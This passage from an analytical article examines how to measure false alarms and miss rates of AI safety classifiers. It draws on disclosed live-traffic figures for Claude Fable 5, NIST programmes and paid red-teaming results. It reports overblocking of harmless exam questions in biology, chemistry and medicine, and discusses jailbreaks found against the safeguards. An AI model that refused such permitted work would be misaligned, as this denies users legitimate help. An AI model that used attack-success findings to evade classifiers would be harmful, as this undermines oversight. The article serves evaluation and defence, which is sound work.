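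A second NIST publication, AI 800-3, is more useful here. It separates a model's accuracy on the particular questions in a benchmark from its accuracy on the wider population of similar questions. NIST estimates the wider accuracy with generalised linear mixed models, a kind of regression that allows for some questions being harder than others. The same approach could account for related prompts in a safety test. It deals with sampling error, but it can't show how a classifier would perform on types of traffic missing from the data.

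Two NIST programmes are closer to the tests needed. According to PYMNTS's *NIST Launches AI Model Evaluation Program*, AITE runs models on data that their developers haven't seen, starting with models that handle both images and text. GovCIO Media's *NIST Launches ARIA to Redefine How AI Is Evaluated* describes a pilot that examines language models in varied real-world conditions. Testing on unseen data would remove the optimistic bias that comes from choosing a threshold on the evaluation data, and testing in varied conditions could show the effect of a change in traffic.

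### What Anthropic discloses about live traffic

Live traffic is the best external data for measuring false alarms, and only the operator has it. Anthropic released the figures below in 2025 and 2026.

| Safeguard | Figure | What it counts |
|---|---|---|
| First Constitutional Classifiers | 0.38% | Refusals on live traffic |
| Constitutional Classifiers++ | 0.05% | Live traffic flagged |
| Claude Fable 5 at launch, all classifiers | Under 5% | Sessions with at least one trigger |
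| Claude Fable 5, limits on AI development work | About 0.03% | Traffic affected (estimate) |
| Claude Fable 5, biology update | About 85% fewer | Switches to a weaker model |
| Claude Fable 5.1, cybersecurity | About 60% fewer | Interventions per coding session |

None of these figures is an FPR, because they include correct blocks as well as mistaken ones. Some still give a useful upper bound on it. Cunningham, Wei and colleagues (2026) measured the 0.05% in *Constitutional Classifiers++* by running their system on real traffic without acting on its verdicts. Even if every flag was wrong, the FPR was only 0.05%, or very slightly more once harmful prompts are excluded from the denominator. The 5% for Anthropic's launch of Fable 5 is a much looser bound, and it counts sessions, which can contain many requests. The 0.03% that Fortune (2026) reported covers a single restriction.

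Anthropic also said that its first classifiers did not increase the refusal rate on live traffic by a statistically significant amount. That could mean the classifiers refused few extra requests or that the sample was too small to show an increase. A confidence interval would have distinguished the two.

The relative figures are harder to use. Anthropic's *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* (2026) reports the 85% drop without giving the rate before or after it. Anthropic checked that the new classifier would still generally trigger on harmful and dual-use research requests, but gives no miss rate. Anthropic's *Made with Fable 5.1* describes the 60% once as a reduction in false positives and once as a reduction in all interventions. Part of the drop comes from a new policy that lets users have the model look for software vulnerabilities. Ending blocks that were correct under the old policy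 doesn't make the classifier more accurate.

Outside tests provide some of the missing evidence. *Fable 5 Safety-Classifier False-Positive Measurement* put 120 exam questions to Fable 5, 15 from each of eight subjects. The classifiers blocked 43 (36%), including all 15 in school biology and 17 of 30 in college chemistry and medicine, but none of the 45 in mathematics, philosophy and econometrics. This breakdown is much more informative than either the overall 36% or Anthropic's figure. The 36% depends on the tester's choice of subjects and doesn't contradict Anthropic's figure. If 5% of sessions each consisted of one question like those in biology, chemistry and medicine, and the classifiers blocked 71% of them, as they did in this test, those blocks would affect about 3.6% of all sessions.

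*Claude's Benchmark Problems* reports that, on a benchmark of agent tasks, Fable 5 passed 22.8% of the tasks it handled itself and Claude Opus 4.8 passed 17.6% of those the safeguards diverted to it, for a combined rate of 22.0%. These rates imply that the safeguards diverted about 15% of the tasks, so the average diversion rate across all sessions may understate how often some kinds of work trigger them.

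An operator could publish its actual false positive rate at modest cost. It would draw a few thousand sessions at random, have annotators label them without seeing the classifiers' verdicts, and report what share of the harmless sessions the classifiers had blocked, along with the dates and the classifier version. Recall on live traffic is much harder to measure.

### When harm is rare and attackers adapt

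One could object that no fixed test can establish a miss rate, because harmful prompts are too rare to collect from real traffic and attackers will use altered versions of whatever prompts the test contains.

Sampling passed prompts by score makes recall easier to estimate when harmful prompts are rare. In the running example, the classifier flags 1,890 of 100,000 prompts a day, and 900 of those are harmful. Suppose annotators label all the flagged prompts, 1,000 of the 5,000 passed prompts with the highest scores, and 3,000 of the other 93,110. They find 16 harmful prompts among the 1,000 and none among the 3,000. This gives an estimate of 80 missed prompts and a recall of about 92%. The upper 95% limits are about 121 missed prompts in the higher-scoring group and 93 in the lower-scoring group, so recall is at least 81% with 90% confidence.

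That took about 5,900 labels, as many as random labelling would need to find 59 harmful prompts. But the low-scoring group still adds 93 possible misses, even though annotators found no harmful prompts in it, and only labelling more of that group would reduce that number. The method also relies on annotators recognising harm, which a well-disguised attack may prevent.

The second half of the objection is right about recall. Tehabsim and colleagues say that their intervals cover known types of attack but not new ones, and they leave out attackers who adapt to the detector. A developer can get some evidence by keeping whole types of attack out of development and testing on them, but the number of types limits what the test can show. If a classifier did well on all 12 types in their study, up to 22% of new types could still defeat it, at 95% confidence. Even that bound assumes that attackers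 invent new types at random, when in fact they look for ones that work.

Another approach is to measure how much effort an attack takes. Cunningham and colleagues paid people to break three versions of their safeguards and counted an attack as a high-risk vulnerability if it got detailed answers to more than five of eight forbidden questions.

| System | Queries | High-risk vulnerabilities | Per 1,000 queries |
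|---|---|---|---|
| Separate classifiers for prompts and answers | 695,000 | 13 | 0.019 |
| One classifier that reads both together | 226,000 | 2 | 0.009 |
| The same approach in two stages | 569,000 | 5 | 0.009 |

These rates are less precise than one would expect from the number of queries. If the first two systems were equally robust and each query had the same small chance of success, the second would compare at least this favourably with the first about a quarter of the time. The result also depends on who attacks. No paid participant found a single method that got detailed answers to all the questions from the two-stage system, but experts outside the programme found one, with substantial effort and automated tools.

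A low miss rate on a fixed test is therefore best treated as a minimum requirement. A classifier that misses known attacks isn't ready for people who are trying to beat it, but catching those attacks doesn't show that it can catch new ones designed against it. This problem is much smaller for false alarms. Harmless users are common, and few of them write prompts to provoke the classifier, so a test on recent traffic can support a firm limit on the false positive rate until the traffic or the classifier changes.

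The classifier may change soon, because each successful attack gives the developer a reason to retrain it. In June 2026, after Amazon researchers reported a way around Fable 5's safeguards, Anthropic trained a new classifier that blocks the technique in over 99% of cases. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) says that the new version also flags more harmless requests during routine coding, but not how many more. Any FPR measured before the update no longer applied. A developer who retrains in response to attacks therefore has to repeat the false-alarm test and the tests on known attacks with every release, and pay people to keep looking for new attacks between releases.
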